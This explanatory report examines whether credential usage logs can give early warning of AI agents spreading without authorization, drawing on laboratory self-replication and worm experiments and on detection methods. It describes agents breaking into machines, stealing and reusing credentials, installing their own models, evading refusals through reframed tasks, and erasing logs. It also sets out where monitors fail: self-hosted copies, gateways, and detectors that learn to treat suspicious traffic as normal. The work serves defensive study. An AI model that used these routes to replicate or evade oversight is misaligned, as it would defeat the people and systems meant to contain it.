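# Credential usage telemetry as an early warning of autonomous agent proliferation

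## What are credential usage records, and when is an AI agent spreading?

Credential usage telemetry is an online service's record of how people and programs use their credentials. A credential is anything that proves to a service who is calling, such as a password, an API key, an access token or a cloud role. Each time a caller presents one, the service can record the time, the caller's network address, what the caller asked for and whether the request succeeded. Security teams have long searched these logs for signs of stolen credentials. The same logs might reveal an AI agent that is spreading, meaning one that gains running copies, accounts or machines that nobody authorized.

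### How an agent calls a model

An AI agent combines a language model with ordinary software, called a harness, that lets the model act. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and the model outputs an action. The harness carries out the action and sends back the result, and the model outputs the next action. This loop runs until the task ends or somebody stops it.

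Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning that an API provider runs the model on its own computers and sells access through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The agent's harness runs on a laptop or a rented server and sends the provider a new request on every turn of the loop. Every request needs a credential, so a task of 200 steps produces at least 200 requests that can be logged. A self-hosted model runs on hardware that the agent or its operator controls, so the calls never reach a provider and no provider can log them.

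### The credentials an agent may hold

The simplest credential is the API key, a long secret string. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, a customer creates the key in a web console, and the customer's software sends it unchanged with every request. The customer also chooses when the key expires, with presets from three hours to 30 days and an option for it never to expire. A copied key works as well as the original unless the customer has restricted it to a list of network addresses.

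Tokens are strings too, but they usually come with an expiry and a narrower permission. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind many "connect this app" buttons, defines two kinds. An access token represents a permission granted by the owner of some data, and the program presents it to the service that holds the data. When it expires, the program can present a refresh token to the identity system (the service that issues, checks and cancels credentials) and receive a new access token. The program never sends the refresh token to the service that holds the data, so uses of the two tokens are recorded in different places, possibly at different companies.

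Cloud platforms, which rent out computers and storage, also use roles, which are sets of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. Amazon Web Services (AWS) issues temporary credentials for a role on request. They last from a few minutes to several hours, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, and the holder can request new ones as long as it still has permission to do so. A customer can also attach a role to a rented machine, which lets every application on that machine use the role's credentials. An agent running there can therefore act with the machine's permissions even if nobody gave it a key.

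Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* defines a service account as an account typically used by an application or computing workload, rather than a person. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* distinguishes it from an API key, which is itself a credential, because a service account has credentials (tokens) that the identity system creates on demand. Anthropic's tokens last one hour by default. A day's log can therefore contain dozens of different tokens that all belong to one service account, so anyone counting credentials has to decide whether to count tokens or service accounts.

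Many agents have no credentials of their own. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes coding agents that inherit the credentials in the developer's environment, such as a key for a code host, a cloud profile, or a publishing token in a configuration file. Most of these are bearer secrets, which work for whoever holds them, from any machine, so the service that receives them cannot tell the agent's actions from the developer's. The US standards body NIST addresses this problem in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, its premise is that companies should treat agents as identifiable entities instead of running them as anonymous automation under shared credentials. This is still a proposal, and today's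 logs mostly come from systems where agents run under shared credentials.

### One log record, field by field

The record below is an invented example based on the sample in AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*. CloudTrail is Amazon's log of actions in a customer's cloud account. We added a count of text, a field from a separate Amazon log.

| Field | Invented value | Meaning | Nearest AWS field |
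| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 02:14:09 UTC | When the service completed the request | `eventTime` |
| Credential identifier | key-4417, service account "report-writer" | Which credential the caller presented (a label, never the secret itself) | `accessKeyId` |
| Network | 198.51.100.23 | The address the request came from | `sourceIPAddress` |
| Client | python-client/3.1 | The software the caller reports using | `userAgent` |
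| Action | Generate text with model M | What the caller asked for | `eventName` |
| Result | Success | Whether the service did it, or which error it returned | `errorCode` |
| Volume | 41,200 pieces of text in, 1,900 out | How much the model read and wrote | `inputTokenCount`, `outputTokenCount` |

(Providers call these pieces of text "tokens" as well, an unlucky clash with the credential of that name.)

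Some fields are more trustworthy than others. The time comes from the server's clock, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, so a caller cannot alter it. The client field is less reliable because a program can report any name. The network address is real in that the server's response went back to it, but a whole office may share one address, and a single machine can route its traffic through many.

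The credential field often contains more than a label. For a temporary credential, the record can also include the role behind it and when it was issued, as AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* explains. An administrator can also require each user to declare an identity that stays attached even when one role takes on another, which lets an investigator trace a series of short-lived credentials back to whoever started it.

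None of the real logs in these examples has all seven fields. CloudTrail's standard fields include the address and the client but no count of text. Amazon keeps that count in the log for Bedrock, its service for hosted models. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* shows that this log includes the account, identity, model and volume, but not the address or client. Amazon leaves the Bedrock log off by default. An analyst who wants all seven fields has to join the two logs, probably through the request identifier that both can carry.

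API providers give their customers similarly incomplete records. Anthropic's *Get Messages Usage Report* uses a format, which the company is replacing with a newer one, that gives the volume of usage per key, service account and model by minute, hour or day, again without the IP address or client. OpenAI's *Audit logs* identify the session or API key behind an action and whether the key belongs to a user or a service account, and they give an IP address for sessions. Providers have access to more data than they show customers. For example, Anthropic has to check where each request came from to enforce a list of permitted addresses.

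The two most important omissions from the invented record are the prompt, which is the text that the harness sent to the model, and the intent behind the request. A prompt that read "copy yourself to the next server" would settle most doubts, but prompts also contain customers' private information, and companies have good reasons to keep them out of routine security logs. (The Bedrock log does store them once a customer switches it on.) Even a complete record shows only that somebody or something used key-4417 at 02:14 to generate text. The reader of the log has to infer whether an engineer, a scheduled job, a thief or an agent acting on its own was responsible.

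### Three things that can grow

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an AI system spreading. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication strictly. The agent must deploy a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision, including its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), application code and runtime environment. Self-proliferation is a much broader idea that goes back to a May 2023 proposal by Google DeepMind and other researchers. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes it as a system earning money, acquiring resources, copying and improving itself, and then using the larger number of copies to earn more.

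The strict definition misses an important case for credential logs. An agent built on a hosted model normally has no access to the weights, so it cannot make a complete replica. But it can still multiply by starting its harness a second time with the same instructions and the same key. Both agents then call the same provider.

It helps to count three things separately:

- **Running copies**: instances of the agent at work at the same time.
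- **Accounts**: identities at a service, each with credentials of its own.
- **Machines**: computers the agent can run programs on, whether it rented them, borrowed them or broke into them.

The number of copies, credentials or servers an agent has can grow while the other two stay the same. Forty copies can share one server and one key, and a single copy can open forty trial accounts or rent forty servers and leave most of them idle. Logs don't measure any of the three directly. Forty simultaneous sessions on one key may come from forty copies or one busy program, and forty network addresses may belong to far fewer than forty machines. From here on, an agent is "spreading" when at least one of the three grows without approval from anyone entitled to give it.

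### Who wanted the growth

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the threat of people deliberately releasing self-replicating agents from the threat of agents replicating on their own initiative. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and covers only agents that act outside human direction, because in the other case the threat actor is a human and the AI is a tool. Anyone reading the logs also has to account for a third, far more common case, in which a fleet of agents is authorized and simply large.

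Suppose the service account "report-writer" normally runs five sessions at a time. One night it runs 400, from the addresses of a cloud platform it has never used before. Perhaps its owner told an agent to keep a service available, and the agent kept starting copies past its quota. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes roughly similar tests, in which agents must balance the load on a running model. Perhaps a criminal stole the key and launched a program instructed to copy itself. Or perhaps the company's engineers moved a big overnight job to a cheaper supplier without telling the security team. All three cases can produce the same usage records, with one credential, new addresses, a familiar client, successful requests and high volume. The cases differ in who gave the instruction and whether anyone approved it, and that information is in a contract, a work ticket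 or somebody's memory.

The runaway agent and the criminal's agent call for the same first response, which is to cut off the credential. The difference matters afterwards, because the owner of a runaway agent will usually help shut it down, while a criminal will try again with another key. Cutting off the approved overnight job, however, harms a paying customer, and harmless jobs like it probably far outnumber spreading agents.

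### What makes a warning early

A warning is early if it leaves enough time to stop the spread. Air and colleagues point out that time is short because nobody can contain a spreading agent at a single point; every copy has to be disabled. Containment has failed once even one copy is running where nobody can find it or switch it off. The API provider can still disable a copy that depends on a hosted model if it can recognize the copy's credential and cancel it, but nobody can disable a copy that runs a self-hosted model on an unknown machine.

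The lead time is the gap between the alert and that point of failure:

lead time = time of containment failure − time of alert

The lead time has to exceed the time people need to investigate and revoke the credentials (cancel them so that every copy stops working). If an agent needs six hours to set up a self-hosted copy beyond the company's reach, an alert after two hours leaves four. If the company needs five hours to confirm the case and revoke the keys, the alert is too late, even though it was correct and came before the failure.

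These numbers are made up, but a timescale of hours is realistic. In one of Air and colleagues' laboratory runs, an agent and its successors copied themselves across three further machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The copies ran their own model, so no API provider would have seen them, and the run is relevant here only for its speed. A security team that looks at one usage total per day, the default in Anthropic's older report, could learn of such a chain of copies only after it had finished.

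Credential records can help detect a growing agent because an agent can hardly grow without credentials. It has to send more requests to a model provider to do more thinking on a hosted model, or to a cloud platform to rent more machines, and both companies already check a credential with each request. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists in security, investigation and AI, call traffic to model providers the most reliable structural detection point now available, since so few companies host the strongest models. They acknowledge that many of the most informative records, such as internal API logs, stay inside those companies. Their ranking rests on expert judgment because there was no confirmed real-world case to test it on when they wrote in June 2026. The incident in which OpenAI agents used other people's credentials happened a month later.

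Another practical advantage of credentials is that the company reading the log can often act on it. Anthropic's customers, for instance, can disable a key and later re-enable it, so disabling one by mistake does much less harm than permanently deleting it.

Can companies that log credential use tell from those logs that an AI agent is gaining unauthorized copies, accounts or machines, early enough to stop it? Direct measurements of agents are scarce. Much of the evidence is about human thieves and fraudsters, whose habits agents may not share, and some is calculated from assumed rates of growth and false alarms.

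## Which steps of an agent's spread leave credential records, and who holds them?

An agent leaves a credential record only where a service requires a credential. An agent that rents servers and buys model access needs a credential at every step, while one that runs its own model on a machine it broke into may need one only once or never. The records therefore depend on which route an agent can manage, and the main experiments of 2026 tested routes with few credential checks.

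### How far agents can spread today

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its "rogue replication" threat model in 2024. Air and colleagues credit it with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The UK government's AI Security Institute used its 2025 RepliBench tests to measure the skills such an agent would need: obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, setting the model up on new machines and staying there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of 20 task families. RepliBench scored each skill separately, so it did not show whether a model could carry out the whole sequence.

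The institute's measured success rate on self-replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but it reported no model that tried to replicate spontaneously. However, Zhang and colleagues, whom Air and colleagues also cite, found that more than half of the models they tested in 2025 did try when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. OpenAI and Anthropic have both removed autonomous replication from their lists of capabilities that call for extra safeguards, which probably makes it more important to detect replication after a model's release.

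Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence in May 2026. Each standard run used two machines on an isolated network. The agent started on one with a single prompt to break into the other, take login credentials from it, and set up a working language model and harness there. A run succeeded once the new copy answered requests. Agents built on Qwen, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents, which run on hosted models, installed a copy of Qwen instead.

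| Agent's model | Where the model ran | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100 chips | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 chip | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 chip | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One A100 chip | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's service | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
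| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI's service | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

(The A100 and H100 are Nvidia chips for data centers.)

Refusals were a weak barrier because the researchers could get around many of them by presenting the task differently. Success rates rose quickly between generations, from 6% of runs for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6 nine months later. The newest hosted model in the test dates from March 2026, so the models on sale now would probably succeed more often.

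The copies could make further copies, though less often. With the larger Qwen model, 9% of second-generation attempts and 6% of third-generation attempts produced a working copy. The 2-hour-41-minute run across four rented machines used the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B.

The targets were easy. Each had one simple weakness and no defenses, and each stored login credentials where real web applications rarely keep them. The researchers also gave the agent the target's address and made sure the target had a suitable chip. They think finding such machines on the open internet is probably the main bottleneck.

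Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, on a larger network of 33 machines. The network was isolated and imitated a company's. The worm used an open-weight language model from 2025 that fits on a single A100 GPU. Over 15 seven-day runs, it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines on average and started working copies of itself on 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the first.

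The setting also favored the worm. Every machine had at least one exploitable weakness, and none had active defenses. The researchers had written tools that did much of the copying, and in the main runs the model used a shared pool of chips, regardless of which machines the worm had captured. In a separate test, the worm tried to set up its own model on a captured machine with a suitable chip and succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

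Guan and colleagues' worm needed about five days to reach half the network, and they expect that time to fall as chips and models improve. In Air and colleagues' tests, a copy took 30 to 60 minutes. The two experiments therefore imply very different deadlines for a security team.

Neither experiment shows an agent spreading in the wild. The nearest case in these sources comes from Priti More and Susmit Yenkar, researchers at the security company Symantec, who put a decoy on the internet that looked like an unprotected AI model and published their findings on 21 October 2026. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that somebody sent the decoy a full set of instructions for an agent that summer, expecting a real model to carry them out. The agent was to run for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human, finding new targets, stealing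 credentials and databases, and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. It would have used whatever exposed models its operators could find for its reasoning.

Poireault (2026) notes in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the decoy did not execute the agent's tools. The capture is therefore evidence of what the operators wanted the agent to do, but little evidence of whether it could have done it. Nor was this a runaway agent, since humans designed and launched it for criminal use.

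There have been similar cases. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three separate operators who used decoy model servers to power offensive tools between March and May 2026. Sysdig, a cloud security company, saw an attacker use exposed models to direct an automated hacking tool on 12 June. Many servers could host such an agent. Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers, in more than 130 countries, running Ollama, a popular program for self-hosting models.

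### The record each step leaves

To spread, an agent has to get access to a model and a machine to run on, and it may also need money or an account. It then has to install a copy of itself and keep its access. The table lists the credential event at each step and who would see it. Most entries follow from how the services involved check credentials, and only a few match events in the experiments.

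| Step | Credential event | API provider | Cloud platform | Identity system | Credential's owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access with a stolen key | Requests with the key from a new address | Yes, every request | Only if it hosts the model | Only if the agent needs new tokens | Usage totals and the bill |
| Model access through an exposed server | None, if the server requires no credential | Only if the server forwards requests to a paid account | Only if it hosts the model behind that account | No | The server's request log, if there is one |
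| A rented machine | An account or role starts a server | No | Yes | Yes, if it issues temporary credentials | Activity log and the bill |
| A machine the agent broke into | A login with a stolen credential, or none | No | Rarely | Only if it checks that machine's logins | The machine's own login log |
| Money or an account | Sign-up, payment, first credential | Yes, for its own accounts | Yes, for its own accounts | Yes, if it issues the credential | Only the victim of a stolen card or identity |
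| A copy that calls a hosted model | More sessions on one credential, or a new credential | Yes | Only if the copy runs on a new rented machine | Only if the copy needs new tokens | Usage totals and the bill |
| A copy with its own model | A login to the new machine, or none | No | Rarely | Only if it checks that machine's logins | The machine's own login log |
| Keeping access | New keys, users or logins; renewed tokens | Yes, for its own keys | Yes, for its own users and roles | Yes, for renewals | The list of keys and users |

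**Model access.** The API provider has the best view of a stolen key because it checks the key on every request. The key's owner mostly sees the bill. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* warns of $100,000 bills within minutes, but a single agent costs far less. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent might generate 5 million pieces of text a day for about $75. At that rate, $100,000 would run one agent for more than three years. If a thief resells access to many customers, the bill will rise noticeably, but the first few copies of a spreading agent could easily go unnoticed in a large company's normal spending.

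Exposed servers are harder to trace through credential records. Markovic lists two kinds among the October agent's targets: self-hosted models left open, and gateways, which pass requests on to a company's paid account. Using an open self-hosted model leaves no record with an API provider or an identity system. A gateway typically forwards the agent's requests using the company's own key and usual address, so the provider would see more traffic from a familiar customer. Only the gateway's log, if the company keeps one, would contain the agent's address.

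**Machines.** Renting a machine requires an account, a payment method and a command to start it, and the cloud platform can record all three. Price is not a major obstacle. Air and colleagues put the price of renting an A100 at $1–2 an hour, so a copy of one of the smaller Qwen agents would cost $24–48 a day to run.

A break-in leaves fewer credential records, but the milestone counts suggest that it often leaves some. In the first-generation runs with the larger Qwen model, the agent logged in to the target with stolen credentials in 31 of the 47 runs without a refusal, and only nine of those runs ended with a working copy. The login came before the copying, so an owner who spotted it would have had a chance to act first, but less than an hour to do so.

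Credential monitoring would have been less useful in the second generation, where the agent gained full control of the target in 107 of 114 runs but logged in with credentials in only 90. In at least 17 runs, it took over the machine without the login that a credential monitor would look for.

Even where a login record exists, it may sit on the machine that the agent now controls. Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so they didn't trust its logs and checked every machine independently. They also warn that a future worm could use its administrator rights to clean logs. Poireault reports that the operators in the Symantec case sent the decoy a separate request containing a script designed to erase logs. This is a good reason to prefer records held by an API provider, a cloud platform or a separate identity system, which an agent with full control of one server still can't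 edit.

**Money and accounts.** Bollinger and colleagues note that people can currently buy model access under a pseudonym, and they caution against assuming that an agent would pay for its computing. They also cite some evidence that agents can handle the paperwork. In the CRUX project, researchers from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere asked an agent to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store. The agent did so for about $1,000, with one human intervention that turned out to be unnecessary. In another instance, an agent invented a phone number instead of asking its operators for the real one, and nobody noticed until they read the logs. A company that uses sign-up details to spot agents should expect some of those details to be false.

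The self-replicating agents in the two laboratory experiments never had to open an account or pay anyone, because they ran on machines that they had broken into or that the researchers supplied. Sign-up and payment records are useful against an agent that pays to expand, but the experiments did not test them.

**Installing a copy.** A copy that calls a hosted model shows up at the provider as additional requests. A copy with its own model needs the weights, about 119 gigabytes for the larger Qwen model. In most successful runs, the agent transferred them directly from the first machine. In some, Air and colleagues report, it downloaded them on its own initiative from Hugging Face, a public library of models. Downloading public weights normally requires no credential and looks the same as the downloads thousands of developers make every day. The researchers note that the other visible traces,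 such as large transfers and new model servers, are also routine wherever people work with AI.

**Keeping access.** The clearest credential trace from an actual agent comes from Guan and colleagues' worm, which systematically reused credentials across machines and added its own login keys. Its copies also pooled the passwords they found, so one copy could log in with a password that another had just taken from a different machine. Each target would record one successful login, which might look normal. An identity system that checked logins for the whole network would record the same account logging in to several machines in quick succession. The researchers stress that their worm made no attempt to hide, and that a different design might not leave these traces.

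On cloud platforms and model services, an agent with a stolen key could keep access by creating another key or user. The service would log this as a separate event. That record matters for the response because revoking the stolen key does not disable a second key made with it, unless the service links the two.

The table omits another possible observer, the software vendor. Many companies use agents inside products they buy, and the vendor holds its clients' combined records. According to Bollinger and colleagues, each client gets a filtered view of its own activity, and only the vendor can see patterns across clients. If such an agent began to use several clients' credentials, no single client could see that it was doing so.

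### Is traffic to model providers the best place to look?

Bollinger and colleagues list 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave, and rate each for feasibility and value. Most have little to do with credentials; they include transcripts that users post online, procurement records and incident databases. Traffic to model providers is rated medium for feasibility and high for value. Replication across infrastructure, together with unexpected external connections, is rated high for value but low for feasibility. Its feasibility becomes high only with regulatory access, meaning legal powers to see data that companies keep private.

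The two ratings differ because they are meant for analysts who work from public information. Such an analyst can find out which network addresses belong to the few large model providers, and may be able to watch for connections to them. But copies of an agent could be on any machine, and the cloud platforms hold the records of who started which server. The low rating applies to these outside analysts. A cloud platform that searches its own logs already has much of the access they lack, at least for the machines it rents out.

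The same distinction makes the provider's position better than the medium rating suggests. An outside analyst sees that some machine connected to a provider, while the provider also sees the key, the account and the volume. The provider must still work out which of its many automated customers is a problem, and the authors concede that volume alone is not a reliable signal.

The paper's summary presents this as the lead interviewees were most confident in, but the phrase "the single most reliable detection strategy available today" comes from one cybersecurity director, and the chapter on infrastructure draws on four of the 14 interviews. Others in that chapter were more pessimistic. A software engineer who builds AI products thought it futile to tell agents from people by their technical traces. A security engineer said of years of attempts to flag unusual server behavior automatically,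 "we never really succeeded at that".

The director estimates that a frontier model needs at least eight to 16 specialized chips, and that some designs need 72 or more. Few companies can supply that many, so an agent that depends on such a model must send its requests to one of them. This reasoning is sound for agents that need a frontier model, but a spreading agent may not need one.

The experiments do not support that assumption, at least for easy targets. Qwen3.6-27B ran on one chip and produced working copies at the same rate as GPT-5.4. The worm in Guan and colleagues' experiments also used a model small enough for one chip, and it reached most of the network without sending any requests to a commercial provider. The researchers had barred it from using any API keys it might find, to show that it could spread without them. Monitoring by model providers would have recorded nothing in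 either case.

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fully self-hosted agent leaves almost no trace for an outside observer. Several of their interviewees doubted that such agents were a near-term threat, and one called local models on hardware costing under $5,000 "really not that smart". The experiments don't quite refute this, because an A100 is not consumer hardware. But Air and colleagues note that their two successful smaller models are small enough to run on a high-end consumer graphics card, so the interviewee's impression of what local models can do may soon be out of date.

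The case for watching the providers is stronger when targets are harder to break into. Against machines with no defenses, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its runs and the best Qwen model in 33%. Real networks have defenses, and an agent may well need the better model to get through them. Guan and colleagues expect that a future worm could also use stolen API keys and cloud machines, which would bring part of its activity back into the providers' logs.

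An agent can also start on a hosted model and then switch to one it installs itself, as the Claude and GPT agents did in Air and colleagues' tests. Anthropic and OpenAI were able to log every request while the agent broke in, moved the weights and started the new model. Once the Qwen copy was running, it no longer needed either company. In this kind of spread, the API provider can give a warning only for about as long as the first copy takes to install, which was at most an hour in these tests.

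## What do unusual origins, concurrency and usage look like in the logs?

A company that logs how a credential is used can compare recent and earlier uses by origin (where the requests come from), concurrency (how many sessions run at the same time) and usage (what the caller does with the access). A spreading agent may change all three, because a copied key is used from a new machine, more copies usually mean more sessions, and an agent that has just found a key may have to test what it gives access to. Ordinary software also changes all three, so a change alone doesn't show that an agent is spreading.

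### Where the requests come from

A detector can look up which organization runs the network behind an IP address and roughly where the address is. The network is usually a better signal than the exact address, which can change whenever a laptop moves. The security company Elastic publishes a detection rule, *AWS IAM Long-Term Access Key First Seen from Source IP*, that raises an alert when a long-lived key is used from a new address. Its listed false positives include travel, VPNs (services that route traffic through another network) and new machines for building software.

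The way client software connects also helps identify it. Before exchanging encrypted data with a server, a program sends an opening message listing the encryption methods and options it supports. The server can turn this list and its order into a fingerprint without decrypting any traffic, as *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) explains. A program can report any name, but its fingerprint depends on the software library it uses to connect. If a caller claims to be an ordinary browser but its fingerprint matches a scraping tool, the claim is probably false.

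These fingerprints tend to be more stable than network addresses, according to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), although one tool can produce several. Different programs can also share a fingerprint, so *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines fingerprints with other connection settings, request headers, timing and browser behavior to identify particular web agents. This should work better against a thief with different tools than against an agent that copies itself exactly. Ten copies of the same harness will probably have the same fingerprint, and so will ten servers on which the customer has installed its own agent.

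**Impossible travel.** For human users, a common origin check is to divide the distance between two sign-ins by the time between them. Suppose somebody signs in from London at 09:00 and from Singapore at 10:30. The cities are about 10,850 km apart:

speed = 10,850 km ÷ 1.5 hours ≈ 7,200 km/h

That is about eight times the speed of an airliner, so two different callers are probably using the credential.

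IP addresses are a poor guide to where people are. A phone that switches from home Wi-Fi to a mobile network might seem to move 50 km in one minute, or 3,000 km/h. *Detecting and Remediating Impossible Travel* (assafyatziv, 2022), a post by a Microsoft employee, describes a system that groups a user's activity into visits to a country and compares the devices and networks seen on each visit. The system suppresses an impossible-travel alert if the visits look similar enough or if both look normal for that user. Such changes, including ignoring failed logins and VPNs, cut false positives by almost 75%.

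Impossible-travel checks reveal little about software, because a company can run one service account in Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore at once. Microsoft's check also ignores cloud providers' IP addresses, since they don't show where a user is. It would therefore miss a spreading agent whose copies all ran on rented cloud servers.

For software, Microsoft uses a different check in Entra, its identity system. It learns how an application normally signs in and flags an unfamiliar network, country, client, credential type or target. It also flags a move between a hosting company's network and any other kind. Learning the normal pattern takes between 2 and 60 days, so the check is of little use for an account that an agent has just opened. It also excludes managed identities, the credentials that Microsoft's cloud creates and renews for a customer's machines and applications.

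**First-use binding.** A stricter test is possible when a credential belongs to a single machine. In 2018, Bengtson, in *Detecting Credential Compromise in AWS*, published a method that he had developed as a security engineer at Netflix. The company had hundreds of thousands of virtual servers on AWS, according to eSecurity Planet's *How Netflix Secures AWS Cloud Credentials*. Netflix first tried to list every address it had used in the past hour and flag requests from anywhere else, but Bengtson's slides show that this ran into Amazon's limits on how quickly a customer can request such data. His alternative needs no list of addresses:

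1. When a machine starts, AWS issues temporary credentials for its role and records this in CloudTrail. The detector creates a table row for that machine and role, with the address left blank.
2. The first time the log shows a request made with those credentials, the detector writes the source address into the row.
3. The detector compares every later request with that address and raises an alert if they differ.

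AWS renews these credentials every one to six hours, and each renewal creates another record, so after six hours the table covers every running machine, including those that started before the detector did.

The method needs exceptions for when AWS makes requests on a customer's behalf, a private connection to an AWS service shows a different address, or an administrator gives a machine a new address. If a thief used the credentials before the machine did, the detector would record the thief's address as the proper one, but it would raise an alert as soon as the real machine made a request. Bengtson suggests running a script that makes a request whenever a machine starts, so that the machine's address is recorded first. Amazon's short-lived cloud functions may not need this script, because Sophos found that a new function instance tries to create a log as it starts.

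First-use binding should catch an agent that copies a machine's credentials and uses them elsewhere. It won't catch an agent that sends its requests through the original machine, a gap that Bengtson acknowledges for human attackers. Two machines behind the same internet gateway can also appear to have the same address, so the agent could move between them unnoticed. And if each copy of the agent uses the role of the machine it has taken over, each credential is used only from its expected address.

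**Current cloud products.** Amazon sells a similar check as part of GuardDuty, its threat detection service. GuardDuty originally raised an alert when somebody used a machine's credentials outside AWS. An attacker could avoid this by renting a machine from Amazon, so AWS (2022) added an alert for credentials used from another AWS account. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* lists both alerts as high severity by default, or medium if the other account is affiliated with the customer's own. Similar alerts now cover some credentials for cloud functions and containers (packaged programs that run in isolation).

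If activity from a remote machine continues, GuardDuty's model eventually classifies it as expected and stops raising that alert for that machine. This makes sense for a company that routes its traffic through its own office, but an agent's activity could also be classified as expected if nobody acted on the first alerts.

API keys for hosted models are harder to bind because they typically don't belong to one machine, but a detector can still link some keys to a broader expected origin. For instance, Elastic's *AWS Credentials Used from GitHub Actions and Non-CI/CD Infrastructure* flags a key when an automated build service uses it and it also appears on an unusual network. Most companies know which keys they gave to their build systems, so these alerts should be fairly easy to check.

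### How many sessions run at once

Little's law, a basic result in the mathematics of queues, gives the number of sessions to expect on a key:

average sessions in progress = arrival rate × average duration

If a key starts 120 sessions an hour and each lasts 3 minutes, the sessions take up 360 session-minutes every hour. Dividing by 60 minutes gives an average of 6 sessions at once. This calculation, known as Little's law, holds even if start times and session lengths are irregular, as long as the averages are stable over the period.

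The average could rise to 60 because the key is starting 1,200 sessions an hour, because sessions are lasting 30 minutes, or because both have grown, for example to 400 sessions an hour of 9 minutes each. A detector should report session rate and length separately. More sessions of the usual length could mean more copies of the agent or more customers, while longer sessions could mean harder tasks or an agent that has stopped finishing them.

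A brief peak of 60 concurrent sessions is much weaker evidence than an average of 60. Suppose a scheduled job starts 60 sessions at noon and another 60 at 12:30. The key still has 120 three-minute sessions in the hour, an average of 6 at once, but the log shows 60 at once for six minutes and none for the rest of the hour.

How surprising a peak is depends on the arrival pattern. If sessions start at random and independently, an average of 6 concurrent sessions produces 15 or more only about 0.14% of the time. A detector that assumes this pattern would raise far too many alerts on real model traffic. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied billions of requests to Alibaba's model service and found that arrivals were often burstier than random and that no single standard formula fit every case. *FineServe* (2026) adds that the usual models of the gaps between requests can't reproduce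 short-term concurrency on their own, so analysts also need to model how many requests arrive within milliseconds of each other.

*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that overlapping requests are normal. It analyzes 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of a platform that hosts models. About half of repeat requests from the same user to the same model arrived within 0.1 seconds of the previous one. Heavy users dominate this figure because it counts requests rather than people. Many requests take several seconds to complete, so a busy key will often have a number of them open at once.

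It is also hard to infer the number of running copies of an agent from request logs. An API provider logs individual requests, and someone has to decide which ones belong to the same session. Suppose each copy spends 20 seconds of every minute waiting for the model and 40 seconds running tools. Sixty copies would have about 20 requests open at a time on average. A single copy that splits its work into 20 parallel tasks could have just as many.

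The customer's size also matters. Five extra sessions nearly double the load on a key that normally has 6 but add less than 1% to one that normally has 600. In one workload that Xiang and colleagues examined, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. An agent with one of those 29 clients' keys could run many copies of itself before the total looked unusual.

Over two days, the burstiness and length of those large clients' requests stayed fairly stable, but their request rates rose and fell. This makes a runaway agent harder to detect, because copies of a customer's own agent would probably send the same kinds of requests as the original and so mainly change the request rate, which already varies most.

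### What the caller does with the credential

A thief or an agent that finds a key needs to check whether it still works, whose it is and what it allows. On AWS, a `GetCallerIdentity` request reveals the first two. The software that normally uses the key has less need to make this request, so the first one from a new network is worth checking. After analyzing the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents made similar identity checks, Elastic recommends watching for it.

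Human thieves do much the same. Wiz, a cloud security company, describes attackers who use a script to test stolen cloud keys and list their permissions for several AI services. The script doesn't run any model queries, probably to avoid detection. A provider that monitors only how much text a key generates would miss this stage, which is the best time to revoke the key.

An agent planning to run more copies also has a reason to find the account's limits. It might look up its quotas, or send more and more requests until the service refuses some. Either could leave records before the bill rises noticeably.

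Current products don't rate these early steps as urgent. By default, GuardDuty gives low severity to unusual discovery requests, such as listing keys or reading a role's permissions. Unusual attempts to keep access, such as creating another key, get medium severity, and unusual attempts to copy data out get high. This order is reasonable for a security team that wants to deal with the worst damage first, but less suitable for early warning, because the earliest alerts are the most likely to wait in a queue.

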